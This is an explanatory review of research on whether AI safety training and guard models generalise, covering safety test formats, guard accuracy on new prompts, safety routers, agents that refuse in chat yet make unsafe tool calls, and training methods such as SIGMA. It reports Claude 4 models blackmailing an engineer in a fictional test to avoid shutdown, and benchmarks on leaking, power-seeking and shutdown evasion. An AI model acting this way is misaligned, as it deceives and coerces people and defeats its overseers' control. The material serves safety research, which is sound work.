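| Model | Request alone | Request with an attack | Choosing a reply | Labelling a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 11.8% | 56.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.1% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 43.0% |

Llama 2 7B Chat, the main model in Bach and colleagues' few-shot test, almost never responded harmfully to a plain harmful request. But when asked to choose between a harmful and a harmless reply, it picked the harmless one less often than chance. Some failures on this task were refusals to answer. For the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, refusals accounted for 13.9 points of the 31.6-point failure rate.

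Giving the models the role of an AI assistant reduced harmful replies under attack in all 13. Asking Claude 3 Haiku to reason before choosing raised its failure rate from 4.3% to 13.9%. With three worked examples in the prompt, 10 of the 13 models labelled replies more accurately, but only 8 got better at choosing between them. Examples in a prompt can also weaken safe behaviour, so responding to them does not by itself make a model safer.

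A poor multiple-choice score could mean that a model is unused to the format or that it doesn't understand what makes a reply harmful. To separate these explanations, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, gave 14 models each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Baichuan2 13B answered all the open-ended safety questions safely but chose the safe option in only 45% of the multiple-choice versions. On ordinary science questions, multiple choice lowered the models' average score only from 81.5% to 76.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could handle the format and had merely memorised how to answer open-ended safety questions.

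This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. For the safety questions, the researchers swapped the order of the options and gave credit only if the model answered correctly in every order, but they describe no such rule for the science questions. A model that always picked the first option would score zero under the stricter rule, however well it could otherwise recognise harm.

Wang and colleagues also added worked examples to the safety questions. A model that improved with examples might only have needed help with the format, while one that didn't might lack the concepts, as they infer for MOSS, an early Chinese chat model that stayed below 11%. With three examples, nine models improved and five got worse. ChatGLM2 6B rose from 17% to 47%, while InternLM 20B fell from 69% to 59%. Judging by the scores, the test had only 75 questions, so changes of a few points mean little. Even a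 large rise doesn't show which explanation is right.

After the researchers trained ChatGLM2 on the correct answers to the open questions, it answered all of them safely, but its multiple-choice score rose only from 17% to 29%. Safety training on one format had therefore not covered the other. Varying the training data with multiple-choice questions from a separate dataset largely fixed this, making the model's answers in the two formats far more consistent. Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

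### New prompts under the same policy

Guard models can be tested for the same weakness by keeping the policy fixed and changing the prompts, the reverse of the policy-change tests described earlier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts, with accuracy falling by 6.5 to 57.2 points in the nine published comparisons.

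The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts, at more than a third, compared with only 10 of the 145 new prompts. A guard that allows nearly everything will therefore be less accurate on the new set, even if unfamiliar prompts don't affect it. Young's totals allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The last column gives a range because the results for the ten harmless new prompts are unknown.

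| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |

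Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points on the new prompts, but it caught about the same small share of harmful prompts in the public and new sets. The three strongest guards did get worse, and Qwen3Guard 8B went from catching nine in ten harmful prompts to about one in three. Young suspects that some guards saw the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that this is unproven. He also wrote the new prompts to be hard to recognise, so their difficulty and unfamiliarity may both have lowered the scores.

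Young recommends judging guard models by how little their scores drop on new prompts. Like few-shot gain, this measure favours models that start with low scores. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, but it missed about half the harmful prompts in both the original and new sets.

### Holding out whole groups

A developer who tests a method on new requests has to decide what counts as new. Slutzky and colleagues kept every run of a test task out of training. If they had split the runs at random between training and testing, the students would have trained on every kind of task before the test.

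In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) show how much this choice can matter. They study safety routers, programs that read each request and decide which of several models should answer it. A router is useful only if it leads to fewer harmful replies than always using the best single model. Their main dataset has 393 requests in seven categories, with replies from 44 models.

Bhatti and Vaddina tested a router that chooses between two models. Compared with the best single model, its rate of harmful replies was on average 2.4 points lower when they divided the requests at random, but about 3.6 points higher when they kept whole categories out of training. Under a random division, the training data include every category, so a router can learn which model handles each one well, but it can't learn this for a category it has never seen.

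Part of the reversal comes from how they picked the best single model. They first used the one with the fewest harmful replies on the test requests, which no developer could know in advance. This gave the single model an advantage of only 0.3 points under the random division but 4.5 points with new categories, because the best model on familiar categories was often not the best on unfamiliar ones. When they used the training data to choose the single model, the router did 0.7 points better on average in new categories, although the median difference was zero and in most cases the router sent every request to the same model.

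The size of the effect depends on the data. Removing the copyright category alone cut the extra value of hindsight in new categories from about 4 points to 1, and only three of seven safety datasets met the criterion Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance. But a developer comparing safety methods can still face the same problem, since randomly dividing the test requests may favour a method that would do worse on a new kind of harm.

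### From chat to action

An agent can refuse a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls, the commands it sends to other software. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in all six models they tested. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. Controls applied while the agents ran reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

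*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safely it used tools. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so a weak signal explains only part of the problem. In most of these reversals, the model made no call at all.

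Anthropic found a related problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of the models' training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had used ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but not for agents.

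The researchers made small changes to some of the training conversations, adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were no use for the requests, but the model then improved faster on tests in which it could take harmful actions as an agent. This suggests that variety in safety training can matter even when the added material isn't directly relevant to the request.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

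Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of training a model to behave well in these agent tests. Claude Sonnet 4 initially took the harmful action in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons.

The most efficient training used conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were very unlike the tests, but the model did as well with 3 million tokens of them as with 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and it behaved better on a broader safety assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good score on a familiar test was a poor sign of how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero,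 but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training used the newer methods.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that safety can carry over from chat to agents. They started with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and a written specification of how it should behave and why. The model wrote 14,274 training prompts about difficult decisions, in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act. It also wrote the marking criteria and graded its own answers. Every training conversation had one message and one reply. The researchers trained one version by supervised fine-tuning on the model's best answers and the reasoning behind them, and another by reinforcement learning.

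| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| SycophancyEval (higher is better) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

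AgentHarm measures how much an agent completes of 176 harmful tasks that need tools, and of 176 harmless ones that need the same tools. Agentic Misalignment places an email agent that faces replacement in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, leak information or commit murder. InstrumentalEval tests for signs of power-seeking, such as evading shutdown, and SycophancyEval tests whether a model still ends up with the correct answer after a user challenges it. After training, the model refused few harmless requests, and its scores on three tests of general ability changed by at most about three points.

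Zhang and colleagues compared their method, SIGMA, with three others. Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model on answers that reason about the specification, reduced the Agentic Misalignment rate to 11.6% with fine-tuning. STAR-1, a set of carefully chosen safety examples that other models helped to make, reduced it to 27.2%. SIGMA also did better than Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. But the training prompts for Deliberative Alignment and Constitutional AI came from a simpler process that didn't use the specification, so part of SIGMA's advantage may come from better prompts.

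Zhang and colleagues kept the tests separate from training, but some training prompts also described agents acting without permission, so the tests differed from training more in form than in theme. The largest improvement came in just three scenarios, and the model may have detected that it was being tested, which the researchers leave for later work to examine. On AgentHarm, which covers a much wider range of tasks, the harm score fell by only about a third.

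These results are compatible with the experiments of Slutzky and colleagues, because the training was so different. The customer-management student was a small model that copied actions without seeing the rules, whereas SIGMA started from a much larger model and trained it to reason about a specification. The specification may not need to explain its reasons, since a version with detailed rules instead of explanations worked about as well. A version reduced to headings worked less well.

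Much of SIGMA's benefit depended on letting the model reason before it acted. With reasoning switched off, the fine-tuned model's Agentic Misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. Its harm score on AgentHarm fell further, to 9.5, but its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 76.7 to 66.4. A company that turned off reasoning to save time or money would therefore get different safety results from those in the table, even with the same model weights.
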